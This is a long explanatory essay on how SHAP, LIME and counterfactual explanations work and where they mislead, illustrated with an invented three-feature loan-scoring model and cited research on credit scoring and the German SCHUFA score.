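# Explaining AI decisions with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals: what the explanations show and whom they serve

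## What is being explained, and to whom

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are methods for explaining the output of a computer model that people cannot easily interpret. They usually work from outside the model, using software that feeds it altered inputs, records how the output changes, and summarizes the results in a form people can understand. SHAP and LIME give each input a number for its contribution to the result. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result.

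A refused loan is the standard example, and it raises different questions for different people. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused, whether it made a mistake, and what to do before applying again. A loan officer has to decide whether to uphold the result or send it for review. The bank's developers want to know whether the model relies on something irrelevant. The regulator cares less about this applicant than about how the model will treat the many who apply later.

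Official definitions of "explainability" differ in the same way. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several of them. US regulators define the term as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", a specification an engineer could try to meet. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, asks for easy-to-understand information that lets the people affected see how the outcome came about. A bank could satisfy the US definition even if no refused applicant understood the explanation. Can applicants do anything with what SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual provides, or do these explanations mainly serve the people who build and check the model? If they mainly serve those people, does the bank still owe the applicant an explanation?

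### A loan model that fits on one line

A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Each fact that goes in is called a feature. The output is often a score, and the bank approves applicants who score at or above a threshold it has chosen and refuses the rest. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from past cases, so perhaps no person ever wrote it down or chose its details.

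An invented model has three features: yearly income in thousands of euros (I), debt payments as a percentage of income (D), and years in the present job (J).

score = I − D + 2J, less 10 if D is over 40 and J is under 2

The bank approves applicants who score 0 or more. Ana earns €36,000, spends 42 percent of it on debt payments and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 36 − 42 + 2 − 10 = −14, so the bank refuses her. The reader can see the formula, but Ana has only a letter and whatever explanation the bank attaches to it.

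The 10-point deduction complicates this model because it depends on two features at once. Someone with Ana's income and debts but ten years in the job scores 36 − 42 + 20 = 14 and gets the loan. If they reduce their debt payments from 42 to 40 percent of income, their score rises by 2. If Ana does the same, hers rises by 12, from −14 to −2, because she also avoids the deduction, though the bank still refuses her. So even in a model with three inputs and one exception, there is no single answer to how much debt payments count.

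Models in real use can contain far more of these interactions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe deep neural networks, in which thousands of parameters interact across many layers, so nobody can conclusively trace the output back to particular inputs. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. Publishing the full specification of such a model would therefore not make it understandable. In November 2025 the ECB, which supervises the euro area's large banks, summarised what banks had told it at workshops about credit scoring. They said they used established machine learning techniques alongside traditional models, and none reported using generative AI for it.

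The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret (Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). The model that scored Ana is a black box only because the bank keeps it secret, so the bank could clear up her confusion by printing one line of arithmetic in the letter. If the bank used a neural network, printing the entire model would not help her understand the decision.

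### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

That leaves a bank with two options. It can decide with a model simple enough for people to read, such as a short table of points or a small decision tree, in which the reader follows if-then rules to the result. Or it can use any model and produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates after the model has given its output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For complex models, they say, one has to settle for a simpler "explanation model" that approximates the original. Rudin turns this observation into an objection. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, a bank could discard the model and use the explanation to make its decisions. A post-hoc explanation of a model too complex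 to read must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives it generally doesn't know where.

The usual reason for using a complex model is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee assume that complex models often predict best on large modern datasets. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also accept that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and suggest that regulators could tolerate less explainable models where they perform better and the bank adds safeguards. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns, such as loan files. In Rudin's own work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from being able to interpret the results and fix the data. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether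 a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Rudin sees a commercial reason for the complexity too, since a company that charges for each prediction has little to sell if the rule is short enough to fit on an index card.

I don't think those cases prove that every lender can switch to a simple model without loss, but they are reason enough to expect lenders to try one first.

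The German credit bureau SCHUFA, whose data lenders consult, provides a current example of a readable score on a very large scale. Its new score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA promises that people can calculate it from their own data "without any statistical expertise". The score needs no post-hoc explanation, since anyone can follow the sum.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on complaints about the credit score that reached local advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres pass on especially striking cases, so the analysis can't show how common the problems are, but it does show what people wanted explained. Some could not work out which factors had lowered their rating when nothing in their finances had changed. Others knew the criterion and objected to it. One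 had lost points for regularly switching to cheaper providers. Another asked, in German, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Showing that the points were added up correctly wouldn't answer that question, because the person wants to know why the bureau awards points for that at all. Even people who know their score may not know how the bank used it in a loan decision, which is one of the gaps vzbv wants lawmakers to close.

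### One decision or the whole model

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one output for one person. For example, Ana lost 10 points because her debt payments were at 42 percent and she had been in her job for only one year. A general explanation, mostly called "global" in the literature, covers the model's behaviour across all applicants. For example, more time in the job never lowers the score, and debts above 40 percent take extra points off for applicants who are new to their jobs. Neither kind can replace the other, since the same deduction matters a great deal to Ana but not to an applicant with ten years in the job.

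Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, connect this to two decisions about trust. A doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to act on a single prediction. Whoever deploys the model has to decide whether it will behave reasonably in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues divide audiences along the same lines, with developers, validators and regulators mostly wanting explanations of the model as a whole and customers wanting explanations of individual predictions.

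All three methods explain one decision at a time. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which divides one output among the features using a formula from game theory. Also in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan on £30,000 a year would have got it on £45,000. An auditor who wants the general picture from any of these methods has to combine many local explanations.

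### Who receives an explanation, and for what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the recipients of explanations into developers, staff who use the outputs, validators such as auditors and compliance officers, and the subjects of the decisions. Developers and case-handling staff both work for the organisation that decides, so they can both be called the operator. An auditor is anyone who checks the system as a whole, whether inside the organisation or at a regulator. The subject of the decision, here Ana, is the affected person.

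These people bring very different knowledge to the same piece of paper. Dhar and colleagues rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field, bankers low on technical knowledge and high on knowledge of the field, auditors in the middle on both, and affected people low on both. They assumed these ratings rather than measuring them. They consider LIME and SHAP best suited to developers and auditors, and would give counterfactuals to bank staff, auditors and affected people. On that view, Ana should not receive a SHAP chart. The international association of insurance supervisors appears to disagree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite its suggestion that an insurer could use SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium.

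The explanation a recipient needs depends on how they intend to use it. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three uses in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

Justification concerns whether the organisation should be using the model at all, which depends on whether the model is reliable, fair and based on legitimate considerations. The evidence is the model's record over the whole population, and assessing it takes statistical training. Huang and Grote therefore assign the work to experts. The operator has to show that the model is sound, auditors check this, and the public is entitled to an assurance that somebody competent has checked. But affected people also ask for justification, even if they can't evaluate a full answer. The German complainant with the flat did so with no training in statistics.

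Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better decision next time. It chiefly concerns the affected person. Ana accepts that the refusal was correct under the bank's rules and asks what to change. Huang and Grote call this setting cooperative because she assumes that nothing was wrong with the decision and that the advice reflects how the model works.

The affected person may also want to contest a decision already made, seeking to have it reviewed or reversed because it was wrong. Suppose Ana has been in her job for three years, but someone at the bank typed a 1. Her true score is 36 − 42 + 6 = 0, and she should have the loan. She needs an explanation that points to the wrong entry. Advice to earn more money would send her off to fix a problem she doesn't have. The bank may have little wish to help her find the error, so Huang and Grote describe the relationship as adversarial, with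 the burden of detecting the error on her.

Wachter and colleagues drew up a slightly different list in 2017, entirely from the affected person's point of view: understanding why the decision was made, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change. They hoped counterfactuals would help with all three. Whether people have a legal right to this help is a separate question.

### What the recipient sees

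None of these people normally looks at the raw output of LIME or SHAP. They see an explanation interface, the layer that presents the explanation to a person and sometimes lets them explore it. *X-SYS* (2026) treats its design as a separate problem from engineering the system that produces the explanations, and it is easy to see why. The bank could present Ana's refusal in at least four ways:

- a list of reasons: debt payments high in relation to income, short time in present job;
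- a bar chart with one bar per feature, pointing one way if the feature raised her score and the other way if it lowered it;
- a sentence: "With a yearly income of €50,000 you would have been approved" (50 − 42 + 2 − 10 = 0);
- a what-if form, in which she changes the figures and sees the new result.

All four would be true of the same model and the same refusal, but they would not be equally useful to her. If the bank has recorded her time in the job wrongly, the sentence about income would not help her discover the error. She could at least use the list to find the right line of her file. With the what-if form, she could type in three years and find that the bank would have approved her.

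Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, reviewed 146 papers on the design of explanation interfaces. Most of the designs were visual, commonly heatmaps, bar charts and trend lines, though text was also widespread. The intended users were professionals in the field of application, such as physicians and financial analysts, in 48 cases; non-experts in 38; and AI specialists in 22. In another 21, the designers did not specify the user.

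## How LIME scores features

The bar chart the bank could send Ana needs a number for each feature. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one way to get these numbers. "Model-agnostic" means it works the same way on a one-line formula and on a neural network.

### The algorithm

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 has five steps:

1. Make altered copies of the person's data. The LIME software makes 5,000 unless the user sets another number.
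2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real person.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the recorded outputs, with the heavier copies counting for more.
5. Report the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

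Here x is Ana's application and f is the bank's model. G is a family of models simple enough for people to read, such as linear formulas, and g is one of them. "Argmin" means the software picks the g with the smallest total in the brackets. The loss, L, measures how badly g reproduces the bank's model near Ana's application, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω as a hard cap on the number of features in the explanation.

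For a linear g the loss is

L(f, g, πₓ) = sum over all copies z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy z, the software takes the gap between the real model's output and the simple model's, squares it and multiplies it by the copy's weight, πₓ(z). The mark on z′ stands for a simplified description of the same copy, for instance "debt payments in the same range as Ana's, yes or no". The weight comes from the kernel, a function that shrinks with distance:

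πₓ(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

A copy identical to Ana has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ, the kernel width, and to 0.02 at 2σ. So σ sets the size of the neighbourhood that the explanation covers.

### One applicant, two slopes

Suppose the software changes only Ana's debt payments, D. With copies at D = 41, 42 and 43, the model returns scores of −13, −14 and −15, which lie on a straight line with a slope of −1. With copies at D = 38, 42 and 46, the scores are 0, −14 and −18. These points don't lie on a straight line, and the best-fitting line has a slope of −2.25.

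Both calculations are correct. The three close copies are all above 40 percent, so the 10-point deduction applies to each of them and doesn't affect the slope. The wider set has copies on both sides of 40 percent, and the line spreads the 10 points over the eight percentage points between 38 and 46, which adds −1.25 to the slope.

The kernel does the same thing by degrees. Put all five copies into one sample, measure distance in percentage points, and change nothing except σ:

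| Kernel width σ | Weight at D = 41 and 43 | Weight at D = 38 and 46 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | almost 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.02 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.37 | −2.08 |

Ana would get one of these slopes, probably without the kernel width σ used to compute it. The bank could choose a width that makes debt look like a minor or major factor and still report a correct fit.

The width can also change the sign of a coefficient. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used a range of widths to explain a model trained on wine data, with 100 repetitions, and found a feature whose coefficient changed sign as the width varied. Depending on the width, a reader would conclude that the feature raised or lowered the output.

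There is no settled rule for choosing the kernel width. *BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the question as open. According to *Green LIME*, a strongly curved model calls for a small width, but a reasonable width is difficult or impossible to specify when the model's shape is unclear. This is a problem because people use LIME when they don't know the model's shape.

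### What the default settings do

The example above uses slopes for simplicity, but by default the software sorts each numerical feature's values into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. Ana's explanation would then have a line such as "debt payments between 36 and 45 percent", with a coefficient for being in that range rather than the other three. To make a copy, the software picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from it. Distance depends only on how many features land in a different bin from Ana's.

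Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features, in a kernel that has 2σ² where the formula above has σ². With Ana's three features, the width is 1.5. A copy that differs from her in one bin then weighs 0.80, and a copy that differs in all three weighs 0.51. The weight of a copy that differs in every bin is the same however many features there are. *Green LIME* reports a slightly smaller default, 0.75√d, which would lower that weight to 0.41. Both defaults define "local" broadly, since the most remote copy the software can produce counts about half as much as one that matches Ana in every bin.

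Garreau and von Luxburg show that the weighting becomes redundant when the width is large. The coefficient for Ana's debts is then the average output over copies in her debt bin minus the average over copies in the other bins. The copies in both groups have many different incomes and job histories.

They also prove that the default explanation depends only on the person's bins, so two applicants who share every bin get the same coefficients, apart from sampling noise. Suppose 36 to 45 percent is one bin. An applicant with Ana's income and one year in the job, but with D at 38, scores 0 and gets the loan. LIME would explain that approval and Ana's refusal with the same coefficients.

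The theory also shows that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from noise. If the bank's model made no use of Ana's postcode, LIME would not give it as a major reason. But a coefficient near zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. In one experiment with a linear model of ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five, and every coefficient dropped to nearly zero. The person whose prediction was being explained was in the middle of the range, so the bins on either side cancelled out.

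In their earlier *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME and found that changing the width could similarly make a coefficient disappear. Their model was 10 times one feature minus 10 times another, and it ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally to the model. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

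### Reading a coefficient

With the bins switched off, a coefficient shows roughly how fast the score rises or falls as a feature changes near this applicant, such as how fast it falls as debt payments rise. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) group LIME with gradients, which are the exact slopes at a point. They prove that gradients are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex.

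Ana would probably want to use the number to work out how far to cut her debt payments. Her score is 14 points short, so with a slope of −1 she would calculate a cut of 14 percentage points, and with −2.25 a little over 6. She actually needs to cut them by only 4, because at 38 percent the deduction no longer applies and she scores exactly 0. Neither slope shows the threshold at 40 percent.

The coefficient measures how the score changes when the software enters a different D. It would be the same even if debt payments had no influence on whether people repay, so it isn't evidence about causes in the world either. It also isn't the bank's reason for refusing Ana, because the bank's rule doesn't deduct 2.25 points for each percentage point of debt payments.

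An odd coefficient is also weak ground for a complaint. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that it can at most expose an error in cases similar to the applicant's, which does not overturn the decision about her.

### Running it twice

The software draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same application can give different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Doubts about this led Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) to propose two measures of how closely repeated runs agree, in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. Several of them worked at CRIF, a credit information company, and they tested the measures on credit risk data.

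The worst past examples come from images, where LIME hides patches of a picture and records how the model's output changes. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports two runs on one image that scored below 0.4 on an overlap scale from 0 to 1, even with 16,384 samples each. The cause was a kernel width of 0.25, the default for images. With 20 patches, a typical copy has about half of them missing and gets a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all the samples therefore have practically no effect on the fit, and the penalty term pulls the coefficients towards zero. The default width is far too narrow for images, while for tables it is so wide that distance hardly matters.

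LIME's output varies less between runs on tabular data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then ran LIME five times and SHAP three times for each of 120 people, with LIME's bins switched off. The median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP, where 1 means an identical order. Age's share of the total score varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. The comparison favored SHAP, however, because Patel's settings allowed it 60,000 model evaluations per explanation and LIME only 5,000. In the median case, the top three features stayed the same from one LIME run to the next. This amount of noise is therefore a minor problem for a bank that lists three reasons in a letter, at least on data like Patel's,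 but if the bank prints a chart with twelve bars, some of the short ones will probably change places between runs.

The stability of LIME's explanations also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores explanations on an index where higher means more stable. On German credit data, LIME scored 0.79 for a random forest but 0.64 for LightGBM, another method that combines many decision trees. LIME scored lower than SHAP in every comparison.

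A bank could hide the variation by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random generator. Ana would then get the same chart every time she asked, but a different seed could have given her a different chart. Repeating the run and printing the range of scores would be more honest. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs LIME and SHAP 50 times per case to estimate the distribution of each feature's score.

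### Applicants who could not exist

More samples reduce the noise, but they don't make the copies more realistic. LIME draws each feature independently, so the copies lose even close relationships between features in the training data. If the bank's model also used age, LIME could generate a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Patel points out that if a program stores occupation as several yes-or-no columns, LIME can generate people with two occupations or none.

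The model will return a score for such a person, but it was not trained on any past cases like theirs. The explanation of Ana's refusal therefore depends partly on how the model scores applicants the bank will never meet. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that this sampling can produce inconsistent explanations. It also finds that LIME struggles to identify the locally important features of a model that uses different formulas in different regions of the data. Ana's model is a small example, because it makes an exception for new employees.

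### How well the line fits

Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that a model might be too nonlinear, even for cases similar to the person's, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits the model and showing that estimate to the user. The LIME software computes such an estimate, the R² score, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the simple linear model reproduces. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

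In Patel's experiment the median R² was 0.545, and 20.3 percent of the explanations fell below 0.5. For a typical person, the linear formula missed nearly half of the variation in the model's predictions around them. Turning LIME's default bins back on raised the median to about 0.62. People who receive a chart based on such a fit ought to be told its R², which the bank could print at no extra cost.

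Even a high R² would not show that the explanation matches the model. The line through D = 38, 42 and 46 has an R² of 0.91, but its slope of −2.25 is not the model's slope at any point, and it puts Ana at −10.7 when her score is −14. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that their simplified LIME normally makes this kind of error at the person's own position, even when the model is linear. R² can also stay almost the same when the explanation changes. When Patel rounded everyone's age to one of three values before giving it to the model, LIME's score for age moved by three times its usual noise, while the median R² went from 0.545 to 0.544.

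### Attempts to repair it

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address instability. The simplest approach is to take more samples until the result settles, and *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many are needed. *BayLIME* combines the samples with prior knowledge about the features. Tan and colleagues draw more of the copies near the original, whereas LIME draws them anywhere and then discounts most of them. Their version approaches the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples. DLIME, an earlier variant, removes the randomness by using real past cases similar to the applicant instead of invented copies. But DLIME needs access to the training data, and *S-LIME* notes that it has trouble where there are few similar cases.

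These methods make the result more repeatable, but they would not have helped Ana, because her two slopes involved no randomness. To address her problem, a method has to change how the width is chosen or replace the straight line. *OptiLIME* (2020) chooses the width automatically by trading stability against R². This replaces an arbitrary setting with a stated rule, although a different trade-off would give a different slope. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the straight line with a tree-like model, on the grounds that linear models can miss the branching rules inside complex ones. Unlike a slope, a tree could in principle show Ana the split at 40 percent.

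A bank cannot easily tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found code for only about half of them, and many of the papers compare their method with the original LIME alone.

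## How SHAP divides a score among features

SHAP takes the difference between Ana's score and another applicant's score, or the average score of a group of applicants, and divides it among income, debt payments and time in the job. These amounts add up to the full difference, whereas the slopes LIME gives for each feature don't have to add up to any particular total.

### Sharing a total among contributors

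SHAP divides a score using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Suppose a singer and a pianist earn €200 a night together. Alone, the singer would earn €100 and the pianist €40. If the singer arrives first, she brings in €100 and the pianist adds another €100. If the pianist arrives first, he brings in €40 and the singer adds €160. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders of arrival, so the singer gets €130 and the pianist €70. In a group of any size, each member's share, called the Shapley value, is the average of what they add over every order in which the group could have assembled.

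In SHAP the features take the place of the musicians and the model's output takes the place of the money. A feature "arrives" when the software enters the applicant's own value for it instead of a substitute. Lundberg and Lee were not the first to explain predictions this way, and they list three earlier methods built on the same rule. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

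M is the number of features, and S is a set of features that have already arrived. The value function, v(S), is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. (3! means 3 × 2 × 1.)

### Ana's refusal, one combination at a time

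The substitute values come from a baseline, the applicant or group with whom SHAP compares the person. Let the bank compare Ana with an applicant who earns €44,000, spends 30 percent of it on debt payments and has been in the job for four years. That applicant scores 44 − 30 + 8 = 22. Each of the three features can now have either Ana's value or the baseline's, which makes eight combinations:

| Ana's values entered | I | D | J | Score |
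|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44 | 30 | 4 | 22 |
| income | 36 | 30 | 4 | 14 |
| debt | 44 | 42 | 4 | 10 |
| job | 44 | 30 | 1 | 16 |
| income, debt | 36 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| income, job | 36 | 30 | 1 | 8 |
| debt, job | 44 | 42 | 1 | −6 |
| all three | 36 | 42 | 1 | −14 |

Ana's income lowers the score by 8 wherever it comes in the order, so its share is −8. Her debt payments lower the score by 12 if they come before her time in the job (from 22 to 10, or from 14 to 2) and by 22 if they come after it (from 16 to −6, or from 8 to −14), because the 10-point deduction then applies. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the share of debt is the average, −17. Time in the job likewise lowers the score by 6 or 16, so its share is −11. The shares add up to −36, which is exactly the change from 22 to −14. LIME's best-fitting line, by contrast, could miss Ana's own score by several points.

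### Why this division and no other

Lundberg and Lee require three things of an explanation that adds up feature scores. The scores must sum to the model's output for this person (local accuracy). An absent feature must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its score must not fall (consistency). They prove that only the Shapley values meet all three requirements.

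An older set of requirements leads to the same result. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists them as efficiency (the shares add up to the total), symmetry (features that contribute identically get equal shares), null player (a feature that never adds anything gets zero) and linearity (a feature's share in the sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each).

The bank's formula has two parts, I − D + 2J and the deduction. In the first part, income adds −8, debt −12 and the job −6, whatever the order. The deduction appears only when Ana's debts and her time in the job are both present. Income plays no part in it, so it gets zero. Debt and job are interchangeable in the deduction, so they share its −10 equally and get −5 each. Adding the two parts gives −8, −17 and −11 again, and no step involved a choice. The general proof works in much the same way, since any table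 of combination scores breaks down into pieces like these.

However, the proof takes the values in the table as given, so it establishes how to divide the 36 points but not whether 36 was the right number to divide.

### A second baseline

Suppose the bank had compared Ana with someone who earns €60,000, has debt payments at 38 percent, has been in the job for two years, and scores 26. Her income would then account for −24. Her debt would account for −9, made up of −4 directly and −5 for its half of the deduction. Her time in the job would account for −7, made up of −2 directly and −5 for the other half.

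| Baseline | Its score | Income | Debt | Job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €44,000, 30 percent, 4 years | 22 | −8 | −17 | −11 | −36 |
| €60,000, 38 percent, 2 years | 26 | −24 | −9 | −7 | −40 |
| both, averaged | 24 | −16 | −13 | −9 | −38 |

Changing the baseline has changed the main reason for the refusal from debt to income, though Ana and the model are the same. This matters when a lender gives the features with the longest bars as its reasons. It also undermines insurance supervisors' suggestion that a company could tell customers a factor had a "40% impact", since Ana's debts had an impact of 47 percent with the first baseline and 23 percent with the second.

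The software usually averages over a background dataset of many applicants, as in the last row of the table, so the result depends less on one odd comparison. Someone still has to choose that dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background changes the quantity being estimated, so explanations based on different backgrounds would disagree even if the estimates were perfect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same observation about a related method, in which an "important" variable may simply be the one whose value lies furthest from the baseline. Income in the second row is an example.

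Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, don't regard this as a fault. They argue that every such method needs a reference, which should be reported along with the other assumptions. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, since "Why did I score lower than a typical applicant?" and "Why did I score lower than people you approved?" are different questions and may deserve different answers. But the bank picks the question, and Ana can't tell which one it picked from a chart with three bars and no named baseline.

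### Filling in the missing features

A second choice is hidden in the value function. When the software enters Ana's debt percentage and leaves the other features open, it has to put something in the gaps. It can take the other values from the baseline applicants regardless of her debts, which the literature calls the interventional version. Or it can use only values that go with debts like hers, the conditional version. In symbols,

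interventional: v(S) = average of f(Ana's values for S, baseline values for the rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among applicants X who share Ana's values for S

Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, and income, debt and job history rarely are.

The difference is clearest with a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the bank also records how long each applicant's employer has been paying wages into their account, and this always equals their time in the job. The model ignores this new feature. If the software fills the gaps independently, the new feature gets zero and the other bars don't change. If the software accounts for correlations, either feature reveals the other, so the two share the credit. Using the eight scores from the first table, with either feature able to stand in for time in the job, the job's share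 of Ana's score shrinks from −11 to about −4.7, and the unused feature also gets about −4.7. Debt grows from −17 to about −18.7, although her debts are the same.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a redundant copy of a feature is added, the two copies together don't, in general, get the same share of the score as the original did alone, and the shares of unrelated features change too. If the original feature is sensitive and the copy looks harmless, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can report different numbers, depending on whether the auditor counted the copy.

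Some researchers want to give credit to features the model doesn't use. If a model refuses people by district and district stands in for ethnicity, a score for ethnicity helps reveal the proxy. Others call it a paradox to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. The second view seems right for Ana's letter, since a bar for something the bank's formula doesn't use would send her looking for a cause that isn't there. The first is more useful to someone searching for hidden proxies.

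Filling gaps independently, like LIME's sampling, can produce applicants who could not exist. If the bank's model also used the yearly debt payment in euros as a feature, some of these applicants would have an income, a payment and a percentage that contradicted one another. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that exploited this flaw with models that discriminated only on real cases and not on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

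The conditional version avoids applicants with impossible combinations of features, but it requires estimating how each subset of features predicts the rest, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

One solution is to use knowledge of causes. If Ana earned more and her debt payments stayed the same, her debt percentage would fall. Causal SHAP values set a feature by intervention and let the features it affects change too, so income would get the credit for the lower percentage. Asymmetric Shapley values, a related proposal, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They give up symmetry and require a causal account of the applicants that the bank may not have. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much the user claims to know.

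### What the calculation costs

The number of combinations grows from eight with three features to 1,048,576 with twenty. If the software averages each combination over 100 background applicants, a single explanation requires running the model more than 100 million times. Two shortcuts are common.

KernelSHAP works on any model. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one changes the weights. For a combination containing k of the person's M values, the right weight is

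(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

where "M choose k" is the number of ways to pick k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the fit to match the baseline's score and the person's own score exactly. For Ana the other six combinations all weigh 1/3, and the best-fitting formula has the coefficients −8, −17 and −11. It is still only a fit. With Ana's debts alone entered, the bars imply a score of 22 − 17 = 5, while the model returns 10. Four of the six middle combinations are off by 5 points in this way.

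The weights also show that "local" means something different in SHAP than in LIME. With 15 features, a combination holding just one of Ana's values weighs 0.067, the same as one holding 14 of them, while a combination holding seven weighs about 0.00004. SHAP therefore has no neighbourhood around Ana, because combinations close to the baseline count as much as those equally close to her.

Solving this regression exactly takes on the order of 2ᴹ + M³ steps, so for models with many features KernelSHAP samples the combinations. Its results can then vary somewhat between runs, as LIME's do. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version, but KernelSHAP fills in missing features as if the features were independent. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore estimates the interventional version.

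TreeSHAP is faster but works only on models made of decision trees, such as random forests. For each set of known features, it looks up in the trees what proportion of the matching training cases ended up in each leaf, the end point of a branch where the tree stores its output. It needs no random sampling, and its running time depends on the size of the trees instead of doubling with every added feature. TreeSHAP also has a conditional and an interventional variant, so two analysts can both run it on one model and get different bars. Günther and colleagues prove that even exact SHAP values are uninformative on trees of unlimited depth.

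### Equal shares for unequal features

Kumar and colleagues also object to the linearity rule, which they call additivity, and their objection holds whichever value function is chosen. The rule makes the Shapley value unique, and it suits models that are themselves sums. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would expect a contribution to be.

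Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each averaging zero. For a person with the values 1 and 100, the output is 100. If either value is missing, the expected output is zero. SHAP therefore gives each feature 50, and it would split the output equally whatever the two values were.

This is a defensible way to divide money, since neither factor achieves anything without the other. The same reasoning gave Ana's debts and her time in the job 5 points each. But it's close to useless for measuring which feature matters more. Kumar and colleagues conclude that SHAP is safe only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. A linear model with independent features is one such setting, but its coefficients would be just as useful there.

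### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva first argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that don't matter and none to a feature that does.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. The person whose output is being explained has a 1 for both features, so the first feature alone guarantees the output.

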